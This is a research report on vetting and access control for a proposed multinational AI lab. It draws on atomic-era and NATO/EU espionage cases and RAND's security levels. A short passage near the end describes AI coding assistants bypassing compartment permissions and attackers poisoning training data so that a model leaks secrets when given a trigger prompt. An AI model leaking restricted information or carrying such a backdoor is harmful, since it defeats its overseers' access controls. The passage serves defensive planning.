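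Canadian investigators had also found Fuchs's name in a notebook belonging to Israel Halperin, a mathematician they questioned after Gouzenko's defection, and had already passed it to Britain. This was weak evidence, because the notebook held hundreds of names and Halperin may have listed Fuchs only because he had sent him magazines in the internment camp. But it was a reason to reread the Gestapo report.

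The Americans had a second chance to vet Fuchs in November 1947, when he came to Washington for talks on which wartime secrets to declassify. A new law had made the FBI responsible for investigating people with access to atomic secrets. But the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the army, cleared him by letter at Britain's request without asking the FBI to check his name. The Nunn May case had not changed the policy of accepting British clearances.

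American codebreakers exposed Fuchs by partly deciphering Soviet messages from 1944 about a source inside the British team. AFSA (1950), a memo from the US military's codebreaking agency, records that the FBI and British intelligence identified Fuchs as that source in August 1949. He confessed the following January, and in March a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, the maximum.

### What Fuchs gave away

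| Period | Where he worked | What he passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 to 1943 | Birmingham | At first his own papers on separating uranium, later whatever he knew |
| December 1943 to August 1944 | New York | The theory and plans of the American gaseous diffusion plant |
| 1945 to 1946 | Los Alamos | The design of the plutonium bomb and early ideas for the hydrogen bomb |
| 1947 to early 1949 | Harwell | British research, in gradually smaller amounts as he began to doubt Soviet policy |

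Gaseous diffusion separates the uranium needed for a bomb by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers. The United States built three kinds of separation plant during the war, and gaseous diffusion proved far better than the other two methods. The Soviet Union could therefore concentrate on it from an early stage. Victor Weisskopf, Fuchs's colleague at Los Alamos, told the FBI that Fuchs could have helped Soviet scientists most by telling them which lines of research to ignore.

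In a statement quoted in the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*, Fuchs listed what he had handed over about the plutonium bomb. The information included the outer dimensions of the explosive shell, the principle of the explosive lenses that would squeeze the core, the approximate amount of plutonium and the problem of setting off the explosive at many points at once, which he was working on himself.

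Fuchs gave the Soviet Union long written reports full of numbers, and its excellent physicists could fill many of the gaps for themselves. Some people doubted at the time that the reports would be much use. TIME's *science problem in security* was too optimistic in suggesting that much of the material might never have reached Soviet physicists in a usable form, on the grounds that such abstract work is hard to explain even face to face.

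Manson Benedict, an engineer who had worked with Fuchs in New York, told the Joint Committee that Fuchs had no detailed plans of the diffusion plant but knew enough to save the Soviets years of development. Karl Cohen, another engineer who had worked with him there, explained that the plant's main features depended on one another, so anyone who understood the theory could work out most of the design from a few of them. A researcher who understood the theory behind an AI training method might be able to reconstruct it in a similar way, though training methods often depend on results found by trial and error that no theory predicts.

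Estimates of the time Fuchs saved the Soviet programme vary widely. The Joint Committee collected most of these.

| Who made the estimate | Time saved | Whose spying |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of Los Alamos | Up to one year | Fuchs |
| Groves | Possibly one year | Fuchs |
| Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission | One to two years | Fuchs and his associates |
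| The Joint Committee | At least 18 months | Fuchs, Nunn May and two others |
| William Laurence, New York Times science writer | Three to ten years | Fuchs |

Later historians have mostly estimated that Fuchs saved the Soviet bomb programme one to two years. The true figure could be lower, because the programme was also short of uranium, which no spy could supply in quantity. Laurence's range is hard to believe, because its upper end implies that the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949, would otherwise have needed until 1959.

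### Whether a second investigation would have stopped him

If American investigators had done no more than reread the British file, they would have found a Gestapo accusation, some unproven doubts and a good reference from a distinguished physicist, and they might well have let Fuchs in. In July 1943 Groves ordered a clearance for Oppenheimer, despite his communist associations, because he considered him essential to the project. Britain had cleared Fuchs for much the same reason, though Oppenheimer, as far as anyone has shown, was loyal.

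Investigators in the United States would have had a better chance than MI5 of linking Fuchs to communism. His sister Kristel lived in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and her husband had belonged to the Communist Party there. Fuchs spent Christmas 1943 with them. His brother-in-law's membership did not prove anything about Fuchs, but this information came from a source other than the Gestapo.

The opposite problem arose with Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian physicist who joined the Montreal laboratory in 1943 and later moved to Harwell. In 1942 the FBI had searched his home in Oklahoma and found communist books and pamphlets. It told the British intelligence office in the United States, but the information did not reach MI5 until July 1950, apparently because of administrative errors. Pontecorvo defected to the Soviet Union weeks later. Nobody has proved that he passed on secrets before he defected.

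In both cases, one government relied on a clearance while another held, or could easily have obtained, information that cast doubt on it. A multinational lab with ten member countries would have more chances for this to happen. Pooling what each government already knows about a candidate would probably help more than having several governments repeat the same interviews.

Refusing Fuchs entry to the United States would have protected the work on the plutonium bomb better than the plans for the diffusion plant. According to Cohen, the British shared information freely among their theorists, so Fuchs already knew the American plans for the plant well before he arrived. He would still have had that knowledge if he had stayed in Birmingham, but he would not have seen the detailed work on the plutonium bomb, which was probably the most valuable thing he gave away.

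Stricter treatment of foreigners would also have missed the Americans who spied at Los Alamos. David Greenglass, an army machinist who had joined the Young Communist League at 16, gave the Soviets sketches of the moulds for the explosive lenses. Theodore Hall, a physicist who arrived from Harvard as a teenager, approached the Soviets in 1944 and never faced trial. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security staff listened to phone calls and read mail but caught no spies at Los Alamos.

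Hiring only people born in the partner countries would have excluded Fuchs and Pontecorvo, but not Nunn May, Greenglass or Hall. It would also have excluded Peierls and Hans Bethe, the German-born head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos. A ban on secondees would not have addressed Fuchs's motive. He was on loan from Britain and drew a British salary, but he spied for a country outside the partnership because he believed in communism, and he would have had the same reason to spy if Groves had hired him directly.

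The Joint Committee mostly blamed the pressure of war. It reported that American scientists almost unanimously believed they could not have finished the bomb in time without their British and Canadian colleagues. An AI lab racing its rivals would face similar pressure to clear people quickly and would be tempted to make the same exceptions for its best candidates.

### Positive vetting and the alliance

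Britain had mostly cleared people by checking whether its records held anything against them. In April 1950, a month after Fuchs's trial, Attlee set up a committee to consider "positive vetting", in which investigators would look into a person's reliability. The committee recommended it for about 1,000 especially sensitive posts, and ministers agreed that November. The government also wanted to convince the Americans that it took security seriously. Kassimeris and Price think the policy would probably have gone ahead even if Pontecorvo had not defected.

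Positive vetting might have turned up more about Fuchs's politics, but it would not have ensured that the Americans heard the doubts MI5 already had about him in 1944. As a remedy, the FBI suggested to the US Attorney General in March 1950 that a foreign security service clearing someone for American atomic work should send a report of its investigation, and that the person should fill in a questionnaire for the FBI.

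The United States nevertheless continued to rely on its allies' investigations. Dean said British and Canadian security officers had visited for three days to compare standards, and that he found the arrangement generally satisfactory. He argued that the FBI could not run its own inquiries in every foreign country, and that it did similar checks for other governments in return.

Historians disagree about how much Fuchs hurt the alliance. Kassimeris and Price call the effect on relations hugely detrimental. *What's the Context?* (2020), an article on the UK government's history blog, notes that talks between the United States, Britain and Canada on atomic cooperation stopped when police arrested Fuchs, but argues that the basic relationship survived. The second view seems more accurate, since the United States was already reluctant to share atomic know-how before anyone suspected him.

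The arrest also caused a quarrel over who could question Fuchs. The FBI wanted to find his American contacts, but Britain did not let its agents see him until late May, more than three months later. British officials said that the law prevented an interview before the trial, and afterwards MI5 worried that a new interrogator would damage the trust its own officer had built with him. The extradition treaty did not allow the United States to try him itself. A multinational lab could expect the same difficulty whenever another member held a suspect, so its founding agreement should give investigators from the affected members prompt access.

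### Suspicion of foreign-born scientists

Kassimeris and Price show that the case also harmed scientists who had done nothing wrong. MI5 had bugged Peierls's telephone in 1949 because he and Fuchs were the main suspects. On the day Fuchs's arrest became public, it sought warrants to intercept the communications of several other atomic scientists. It also kept Herbert Skinner, Fuchs's superior at Harwell, and his wife Erna under surveillance for many months. When Erna's father fell ill in New York, MI5 had Arnold press Herbert to call off a visit. Investigators found nothing incriminating against the couple, but their vetting reports still described Erna as a slight risk because she had communist friends.

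At Harwell, some members of Fuchs's old division had to move to administrative jobs, and others left. TIME's *GREAT BRITAIN* describes Boris Davison, a Russian-born mathematician who took over many of Fuchs's hardest calculations. He had full clearance and passed another check after Pontecorvo fled.

In October 1950 the Sunday Express printed photographs of six atomic scientists on its front page under the headline "Perturbed Men", although it accused none of them of anything. Peierls, one of the six, wrote to the paper that he was not perturbed and trusted the public to be fair. In the House of Lords, Lord Teviot called for Britain to stop employing scientists from former enemy countries.

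MI5 officers began to question the loyalty of foreign-born scientists in 1946, before Fuchs was caught, even though the only atomic spy Britain had caught by then, Nunn May, was born in Britain. Many of the refugees had become British and helped build the bomb, but their clearances did little to protect them from doubts about their origins. The wife of one foreign-born scientist later admitted that she had been secretly pleased when Guy Burgess, Donald Maclean and Kim Philby turned out to be spies, because they were thoroughly British and had been to Cambridge.

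## Vetting when members do not trust each other's clearances

Britain cleared Klaus Fuchs without knowing he was a spy because its checks were too weak to catch him. A member of a multinational AI lab could have worse reasons to distrust another member's clearances. A foreign spy might be working in that member's vetting office, or the member might be clearing a spy it sent itself. Money and training can improve weak checks, but they won't solve either of these problems.

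### The Russian spy who ran Estonia's clearances

Herman Simm was Estonia's national security authority from June 2004 to November 2006 and decided which Estonian officials could see NATO and EU secrets. He was also a Russian agent, and the Estonian Security Police's *Annual Review 2008* dates his spying from the summer of 1995 to his arrest in September 2008.

Simm's job also gave him access to private details about other people. *New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy* (Schmid and Ulrich, 2010) reports that he had to answer up to 60 questions about each candidate, including their hobbies and any weakness for cars, women or alcohol. The Security Police found that he collected personal data that could help Russia draw other Estonians into treason. They do not accuse him of clearing another Russian agent, but he was well placed to do it.

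Estonia had vetted Simm several times. He had been a colonel in the Soviet police and a KGB informant, but the KGB left no list of its agents in Estonia. When he joined the defence ministry in 1995, the law gave the Security Police ten days to check him. They found no reason to refuse him, and later checks found nothing either. The Security Police maintain that Russia had not yet recruited him when they checked him. This is doubtful, because by their own account he began spying months before his first access permit, which dates from late November 1995.

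His spending might have exposed him. *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* (Lobjakas, 2009) describes frequent holidays, a collection of expensive paintings and about half a dozen properties, none of which prompted the authorities to ask questions earlier.

Accounts of the damage differ. According to Schmid and Ulrich, a classified NATO report called Simm the "most damaging" spy in the alliance's history and estimated that he had passed on thousands of documents. Estonia's Security Police could list at least 362 classified documents from other countries and international organisations, and their director said there had been "no irreversible catastrophe". Estonia had an obvious interest in playing the case down, and NATO's investigators had good reason to assume the worst.

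### Hungarian intelligence officers in Brussels

In October 2025 the Hungarian outlet Direkt36 and its Belgian and German partners reported that Hungarian intelligence officers, posing as diplomats at the country's mission to the EU, had tried to recruit Hungarians at the European Commission between 2012 and 2018 (Panyi 2025, *Inside the Fall of Viktor Orbán’s Secret Brussels Spy Network*).

The intelligence service profiled every Hungarian at the Commission who might be useful, partly using state databases, and then chose whom to approach. One officer asked an official to sign a recruitment paper and offered to find funding for an organisation the official cared about. Another asked for internal documents, saying "we're both Hungarians, working for the same goal". Officials working on economic policy complained that officers told them what to rewrite in draft reports.

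One of these officers later joined an EU counterintelligence unit as a seconded national expert. A Hungarian official who had met the officer for coffee told Panyi that the post gave access to the European Commission's entire personnel database. This official and a colleague wrote to the security department, which told them the matter was not serious and the secondment would end in a few days anyway. When the story came out, a reporter asked the Commission why it had not checked the officer's background, and its spokesperson had no information.

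The Commission set up an internal group to investigate the allegations (Euronews, 2025) and closed the inquiry in May 2026. Telex's *Hungarian spy ring targeted EU officials, Commission probe concludes* (2026) summarises the inquiry's findings from a document obtained by Politico. The Commission confirmed that Hungary had sent several intelligence officers to Hungary's mission between 2013 and 2016, and that they had approached Hungarian officials for detailed information about the Commission's work. It knew of no "serious" security breach. *EU clears Hungary's Várhelyi in Brussels spying probe* (Zsiros, 2026) reports that the Commission also found no evidence that the officers had recruited any of its staff.

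The person cleared was Olivér Várhelyi, who ran the Hungarian mission from 2015 to 2019 and is now a European commissioner. He denied knowing about the network. According to a letter published by The Good Lobby (2025), a former head of Hungarian intelligence publicly confirmed that the network existed and that the country's leaders directed it.

Hungary's attempt to recruit EU staff is therefore well established, but it is not clear whether anyone agreed. The Commission found no recruits, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because it acknowledged that it had limited investigative tools. It also believes the activity stopped in 2016, whereas one of Panyi's sources describes meetings with an officer until 2017.

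The EU's clearance procedure may even have helped the Hungarian officers, because a hostile government can tell from clearance requests which of its citizens do the most sensitive work. A Commission official told Panyi that the EU "practically paints a target on its own people".

An AI lab would also find it harder to define spying. Gerhard Conrad, a former head of the EU's intelligence analysis centre, told the reporters that a diplomat may lawfully gather information through conversation, but breaks the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations by paying for it or asking someone to sign a recruitment paper. Member governments would expect to hear informally from their own engineers at the lab. The founding agreement would have to specify which conversations count as spying, or each government would define it in whatever way suited it.

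### Six arrangements

The table compares six ways to handle distrust between members.

| Arrangement | Against weak checks | Against a spy in a vetting office | Against a member that sends spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Only if members really meet common standards | No help | No help |
| Inspection of vetting offices | Good | Poor | No help |
| Vetting by the host or leading state | Good | Good, unless the spy is in the leader's office | Good, unless the leader is the sender |
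| A veto for every member | Good | Good, but more offices hold the files | Good |
| A joint vetting board | Good | Mixed, since a spy could sit on the board | Good, if the sender can be outvoted |
| The lab's own security service | Limited by access to records | Good, if it hires carefully | Good, if it takes no secondees |

### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, members accept each other's clearances without repeating the investigation. This is quick, and no country has to send its files abroad. The EU's system is close to this. The Council of the European Union sets minimum standards, which members apply under their own laws, so that each can be sure the others protect EU secrets equally well.

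Common standards help only against weak checks, and only if members follow them. Governments that formally accept a clearance they distrust tend to share less. According to Lobjakas, the United States, Britain, France and Germany carefully filtered what they gave NATO, which probably limited the damage Simm could do. When Panyi's investigation appeared, Belgium officially ranked Hungary as a "blue" (cooperative) country, as opposed to a "red" (hostile) one such as Russia. In private, Belgian intelligence increasingly regarded Hungary as "purple" and mostly sent it low-risk reports, mainly because the Hungarian government was close to Moscow. That government has since lost power.

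NATO members who distrust each other's clearances can quietly share fewer reports, and the alliance can survive that. A team training a model has to work on the same code, so a government that distrusted a team member's clearance would have to keep its best methods and engineers out of the lab, and the lab might never learn why.

### Inspecting members' vetting offices

Inspectors could visit each national authority, check how it trains its investigators and reinvestigate a sample of the people it had cleared. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 23 September 2013* (2013), which contains the clearance rules described earlier, already provides for visits to check the security measures of outside countries and organisations that receive EU secrets. Similar visits to a lab's members would be the most direct way to fix weak checks, particularly in small countries with little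 vetting experience.

They would have done little about Simm. Before Estonia joined NATO, experts examined its system for protecting state secrets and found that it met the alliance's requirements. Simm was then in charge of protecting secrets at the defence ministry. The Security Police described him as careful, punctual and demanding, so he would probably have made an excellent impression.

Inspections would be more useful if they covered the people who run the offices as well as the offices' procedures. The founding agreement could require another member to vet the head of each national authority and examine that person's finances every year. These checks might well have caught Simm, given his houses and paintings.

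Inspections would not catch a member that sent its own spies, since the member could prepare a clean file for each of them. If inspectors reinvestigated one case in twenty, they would have a 5% chance of opening any particular spy's file, and they might still find nothing wrong with it.

### Vetting by the host or leading state

One government could instead investigate every candidate itself. Belfield's allied partnership, in which the US national security community would run personnel security, is a version of this. A single standard then applies to every candidate, and nobody has to rely on clearances from a member with a poor vetting office or hostile intentions.

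If the leader alone vetted staff, the other members would have to trust it completely. Robert Hanssen, arrested in 2001, sold secrets to Moscow while working in counterintelligence at the FBI. Someone like him in the leader's vetting office could compromise the whole lab, because no other government would be checking the office's decisions. The leader could also place its own agents in the lab unopposed.

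Even an honest leading state would gain an unfair advantage, because it would hold detailed personal files on every other member's best engineers, including their debts, relatives and weaknesses. Hungary could build profiles only of its own citizens at the Commission, whereas the leading state would have better material on citizens of every member and might find it hard not to use it.

It would still need records from each candidate's own country. If the Japanese government sent incomplete records about a Japanese engineer, the leader would again be relying on another country's word without realising it.

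### A veto for every member

The lab could send each candidate's questionnaire to all the members, give them a fixed time to investigate, and reject anyone a member objected to. A government trying to place an agent would then have to get that agent past every other member, as would a spy who ran one member's vetting office.

More vetting offices would also mean more places for files to leak from. Suppose, for illustration, that each office has a 5% chance of employing someone like Simm. The chance that at least one office does would be about 23% with five members and 40% with ten. A hostile service with such a source would know the weaknesses of everyone who worked at the lab, even if it never got an agent inside.

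Members would sometimes use the veto for reasons other than security, much as Iran did with the IAEA's inspectors. A government might block a rival's most talented engineer, or offer to drop an objection in return for a senior post. Limiting each member to a few vetoes a year would make this harder, and an independent panel like the one suggested earlier could hear further objections. But a member that had used all its vetoes would be furious if the panel admitted someone that member believed to be a spy.

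### A joint vetting board

Members could send vetting officers to a joint board, which would read the evidence and vote on each candidate. The candidate's own government could give evidence but not vote. MI5 might have learned of Bruno Pontecorvo's communist books years earlier through such a board.

Simm's career shows how damaging a leak of what such a board knows could be. As Estonia's head of security, he attended NATO's annual security conferences in Belgium and two conferences on counterespionage. At one of these, in the Dutch town of Brunssum in 2006, Schmid and Ulrich report that participants received a CD with the names of all known and suspected Russian spies in NATO and details of double agents. Simm passed it to his Russian handler and received a €5,000 bonus.

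Intelligence services know about cases like this, so they would probably keep their best evidence away from the board. The board would then have to decide using only what services were willing to share, which is often the least useful information. Small panels, chosen at random for each case, would reduce how much any one officer saw. Services might also agree to answer a narrow question, such as whether they had evidence that a candidate had met a foreign intelligence officer, without revealing where the evidence came from.

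### A security service belonging to the lab

The lab could also employ its own investigators, who would answer to its governing board. They would vet recruits before hiring them and keep watching for trouble after the recruits started work.

AI companies have been building counterintelligence teams. Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that Anthropic had hired 33 people for this work by mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, compared with nine the year before, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs paid between $200,000 and $500,000.

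A multinational lab could easily afford this. A team of 45 officers at $500,000 each would cost $22.5 million a year, against a staff budget of about €1.5 billion in the 2024 plan for a CERN for AI. Finding the people would be harder. A former US Secret Service agent told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeds supply.

The companies recruit heavily from American intelligence. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own staff. This is normal for an American company. If a multinational lab hired from the same pool, its security service would be full of one member's former intelligence officers, and the other members would reasonably wonder whether those officers still had ties to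 their old agencies.

The hiring figures are good evidence that the companies are worried, but they do not show whether the new teams catch spies. The threats the companies describe suggest that checks before hiring are not enough. Anthropic told US regulators that people had applied for jobs under false identities, and that state-backed groups or competitors could pressure employees after they joined. In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer for planting a listening device in a company conference room. The US Justice Department alleged that he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family.

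Senior staff need monitoring too. Nvidia's chief executive lost his job in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a woman US officials believe is a Chinese agent. China denies spying, and the company's board does not think any secrets got out. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence officer, told Fortune that an executive in such a relationship may be unwilling to listen by the time security staff raise concerns. A lab's security service should therefore be able to investigate the director without the director's permission.

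The staffing of the European Commission's own security service is a useful example of what to avoid. The Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2026) advertises a counter-terrorism job for a secondee in the service's investigations unit, whose roughly 45 staff also handle counterintelligence. The successful candidate would have to hold or obtain a national security clearance. EU governments must submit applications through their missions in Brussels, and Hungarian intelligence officers had been working under cover at Hungary's mission.

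In an earlier notice for the same unit, the European Commission said it screens all staff with a non-European nationality. That is a reasonable precaution against outside powers, but it would have missed Hungarians working for Hungary. An AI lab should keep secondees out of its security service and never let officers investigate a case involving their own country.

It would still lack police powers and access to national records, so it could not replace the members' authorities entirely. But it can see what staff do at work. For example, only the lab would know that an engineer had started copying files on other teams' experiments, even if a national authority knew that she had a communist uncle.

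### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people apply to the lab, and one member has sent two of them as agents. Each check catches half of the agents and wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants, except that the member that sent the agents always passes them. Nobody knows the real detection rate, and half may be too high, considering how often Simm passed.

If *k* independent checks could catch the agents, and a rejection at any of *n* checks excludes an applicant, then on average:

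agents who pass = 2 × 0.5^*k*

honest applicants lost = 1,998 × (1 − 0.95^*n*)

If five members each have a veto, *n* is five but *k* is only four, because the sending state's check offers no protection against its own agents.

| Arrangement | Agents who pass, on average | The same, if all checks miss the same agents | Honest applicants lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sending state's check alone | 2 | 2 | 100 |
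| One independent check | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Two independent checks | 0.5 | 1 | 195 |
| Five members, each with a veto | 0.13 | 1 | 452 |
| Five members, two objections needed | 0.63 | 1 | 45 |

With one independent check, there is a 75% chance that at least one agent passes. With two checks the chance falls to 44%, and with a veto for each of the five members it falls to 12%. But the vetoes also turn away almost a quarter of the honest applicants. If only 100 of those applicants could lead the training of a frontier model, the lab would lose about five of them to a single check and 23 to the vetoes.

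The returns also diminish quickly. Going from one check to two stops half an agent more on average, but rejects 95 more honest applicants. Going from two checks to five vetoes stops less than another half and rejects a further 257. If one of the two checks belongs to the sending state, the lab loses 195 honest people and an average of one agent still passes, so the second check stops no additional agents.

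A single check would turn away about 100 honest people for each spy it caught, and the five-member veto would turn away about 240. A rejection is therefore very poor evidence that someone is a spy, so the lab should offer rejected candidates lower-tier work where it can and keep their names out of the press.

Requiring two objections does better on both counts than a single independent check, though the lab would have to pay for five investigations of each candidate. A joint board could use this rule if its members investigated separately and recorded their views before meeting. If they discussed the candidate first, they would probably share one another's mistakes.

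These figures assume that each check catches agents independently of the others, but investigators use similar questionnaires, look for similar warning signs and miss similar people. If every check misses the same half of agents, five vetoes stop no more agents than one check does, and the lab still loses 452 honest applicants. Suppose instead that only a quarter of agents are undetectable by any check, and that each check catches two thirds of the rest, so that it still catches half overall. An average of 0.52 agents would then pass the five-member veto, four times as many as in the table.

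Published or leaked criteria can create such a blind spot. The columnist Leivat writes that NATO members agreed not to reject former Communist Party members automatically, but to refuse anyone who had attended one of the party's elite schools. Russian handlers could then tell their agents to hide their schooling. A sixth country using the same questionnaire would not have helped. A different kind of check, such as monitoring what people copy at work, would be more useful than another background investigation.

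### Who would hand over files on their citizens

All of these arrangements except mutual recognition work better if governments share what they know about candidates, but governments have good reasons to refuse. A vetting file can reveal informants and surveillance methods, and anyone who reads it learns how to blackmail the candidate. A government that sends one abroad risks giving it to a spy like Simm in the receiving government.

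Small members would probably share the most, because they depend on the lab more than it depends on them. Countries with large intelligence services would share the least, even though they would hold the most useful information about other members' citizens. They could use that information to object to candidates without explaining why. Even a rule that every member must hand over files would therefore work very unequally.

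The candidates themselves are a less controversial source of information. The lab could ask them to fill in its own questionnaire, provide their financial records and name former colleagues for its investigators to interview. It would then need much less from their governments, perhaps only answers to a short list of standard questions. But a trained agent would hand over well-prepared documents.

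The lab should also be careful about what its clearance requests reveal. If it requested clearances only for upper-tier staff, each home government would receive a list of its citizens with access to the most sensitive secrets, as Hungary could from the EU. Requesting the same clearance for everyone, including accountants and cleaners, would hide for a while which people had that access. In a lab of 1,000 people with 200 upper-tier posts, only one request in five would concern a sensitive job. But the extra investigations would add to the delays, and a determined government could find out who did what by asking around.

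### Whether the United States and China could agree

Most proposals for a multinational AI lab leave out either the United States or China. If both joined, each would assume that the other had sent spies.

Mutual recognition would be worthless between governments that do not trust each other's clearances. Neither government would allow the other's inspectors into its vetting offices, because they could learn how it catches foreign agents. Vetting by a leading state would fail because the governments would not agree on who should lead, and a joint board would bring together officers whose main job was to deceive one another.

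China and the United States could more plausibly accept a veto, which protects each side without requiring it to reveal anything. Each would probably block almost all of the other's engineers, so the sensitive teams would consist of people from third countries whom both governments could tolerate. By the earlier figures, excluding everyone with a first degree from China or the United States would remove slightly over half of elite AI researchers. Such a lab could probably still run safety tests or inspect other people's models, but it would struggle to build the best models in the world.

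The lab's own security service might also be acceptable if it excluded former intelligence officers from either country. Officers from neutral countries could monitor the computers and investigate leaks. But they would have trouble checking anyone's history in either country, and both governments would try hard to recruit them.

Such rivals might more realistically assume that some staff report to Beijing and others to Washington. If the lab openly gave both governments the same account of its methods, the governments would have less reason to steal those methods, and the lab's security service could concentrate on sabotage and on spies from outside the membership. Neither government is likely to accept this arrangement while it believes it can stay ahead on its own.

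## Limiting what staff can reach inside the lab

Even good vetting will miss some spies, and members that distrust one another may never agree on how to vet staff. A lab can reduce the damage by limiting what each person sees, whether or not it trusts them. General Groves did this when he refused Allan Nunn May a fourth visit to Chicago, which kept secrets from a Soviet spy whom Groves did not suspect.

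Access limits can depend on a person's role or nationality. Role-based limits give everyone who tests models the same access, whatever their nationality. Under nationality-based limits, an American and a Briton in the same job can have different access.

### The plutonium bar at Los Alamos

Nineteen British scientists eventually worked at Los Alamos. According to Fakley's *The British Mission*, they worked alongside Americans in existing groups, except those that prepared plutonium or worked on its chemistry and metallurgy.

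The bar protected practical knowledge of how to turn plutonium into a usable metal, which any country would need to build a plutonium bomb. Much of this knowledge was tacit, and a visitor could pick it up only by working in those groups. The Americans were probably thinking about the years after the war, since the Quebec Agreement also let them limit Britain's commercial gains from the project.

The British still had access to much of the work. Six of the nineteen headed joint groups and a seventh headed a section. Otto Frisch's group was the first to demonstrate the critical mass of uranium-235, and Egon Bretscher joined a group that was already thinking about fusion weapons. Most of the others worked on bomb assembly and implosion, which used explosives to squeeze the plutonium core. One of them, James Tuck, suggested the explosive lenses that squeezed the core evenly, so the project could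 not realistically have kept the lenses secret from the British.

The bar on British staff joining plutonium groups did not cover implosion, so Klaus Fuchs, who worked on implosion, could pass the bomb's design to the Soviet Union without joining one. The bar made some sense as a way to slow a British bomb programme, but it was a poor defence against Soviet spies, who came from both Britain and the United States.

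### RAND's five security levels

In RAND's study of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind better AI systems, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mostly on limiting access by role. They describe five security levels, each of which is meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last and adds to the measures of the levels below it. The table lists the main additions that affect staff.

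| Level | Attacker it should stop | Compartments | Rules for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | None | Nothing specific to insights |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Informal sharing on a need-to-know basis | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and separate secrecy agreements | Screening of recruits, monitoring of unusual computer use, spot checks, no personal devices for research |
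| 4 | A state operation with 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Encryption between compartments, few or no shared resources | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights, strict rules on foreign travel, reporting of relationships, review of publications |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Nobody works in more than one top compartment | Cleared staff only, no remote work, further travel limits, living quarters on site |

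Two-person access prevents an insider acting alone from opening the most sensitive material. In a multinational lab, the two people should come from different countries. Level 4 also includes compulsory holidays and job rotation, because a stand-in may notice something the usual person has been hiding. It also includes the "canary trap", in which a lab plants false information to trace a leak. This would be risky in a research team, since engineers might waste weeks acting on a false result.

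Level 3 is meant to handle an insider who has little outside help. A secondee spying for her own government has an intelligence service behind her, so a multinational lab that fears spying by its members should aim for level 4 or higher. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a planted employee at level 4 could reach only one area of knowledge, although the lab would still find it hard to identify her. Their level 5 requires staff to have security clearances, but this would add little protection if her own government had cleared her.

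The study's experts rated how feasible each of 44 kinds of attack would be for each class of attacker, on a scale from one to five. They judged several feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with outside software and tricking staff. The list also included former employees. This is a serious problem for a lab that plans to send people home, because every returning secondee is a former employee. The lab has to limit what secondees can reach before they leave, because it cannot take back what they have learned.

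The restrictions would start to affect research at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 would "fundamentally reshape" how an organisation works. The ban on working in two top compartments would be especially difficult, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The isolated buildings required at level 5 could take years to construct.

A lab can protect some assets more strictly than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that holds its model weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. This would suit member states that want to guard the finished model and see the return of know-how as a benefit of joining, but not those that want to keep the methods secret. Anyone who obtained the weights could also infer some of the techniques behind them.

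### When a member state pools what its staff know

Compartments work only if people in different ones do not share what they know. Secondees from the same country could share it once they returned home, or their ministry could interview them separately and combine their answers.

Suppose a lab divides its training know-how among five compartments and assigns each engineer to one of them at random. If a member has *s* engineers there, the chance that they cover all five compartments between them is:

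1 − 5(0.8)^*s* + 10(0.6)^*s* − 10(0.4)^*s* + 5(0.2)^*s*

| Engineers from one member | Chance of covering all five compartments |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 20 | 94% |

Role limits alone would therefore keep a small member, but not a large one, from learning the full set of methods. The lab could also close one compartment to each member's nationals, much as the Manhattan Project closed the plutonium groups to the British. With ten members and five compartments, each compartment could exclude the nationals of two members. This would be fairer than singling out one country, but the largest member would probably refuse to be excluded from any compartment.

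### How AI assistants can undo compartments

Compartments also depend on software that checks whether a person may open a file. An AI coding assistant can accidentally bypass these checks. It is more useful if it can read a lot of code, so a lab may be tempted to let it read everything. If an engineer then asks why her training run keeps failing, the assistant might suggest a fix from another compartment's code, revealing a secret to her without her opening a restricted file.

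Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier AI companies are increasingly worried about this. An attacker could also plant training data that makes a model leak insights when someone enters a particular prompt.

A lab could limit an AI assistant to the permissions of the person using it. This would not be enough if the lab had trained the assistant on its internal code, because the assistant could repeat what it had learned without opening any file. RAND's level 2 therefore includes controls on using insights as training data, and level 4 bans coding assistants that do not run locally. Using a separate assistant for each compartment would be safer still, but it would cost more, and each assistant would have less information to draw on.

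Just Security recommends that labs log employees' prompts to internal models and the outputs. Logs of who opened which file, the usual method in other industries, would miss most leaks through these models.

### Nationality limits in American law

A lab in the United States would face nationality limits that its members had not chosen. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is legally treated as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this is the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident.

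US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. An employer must therefore check whether it needs a licence before showing certain technology to a Portuguese engineer on a work visa, but not before showing it to a Chinese engineer with a green card.

License exceptions cover some technology for citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. An employer must submit a separate application with a résumé for each person, and the employee must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides.

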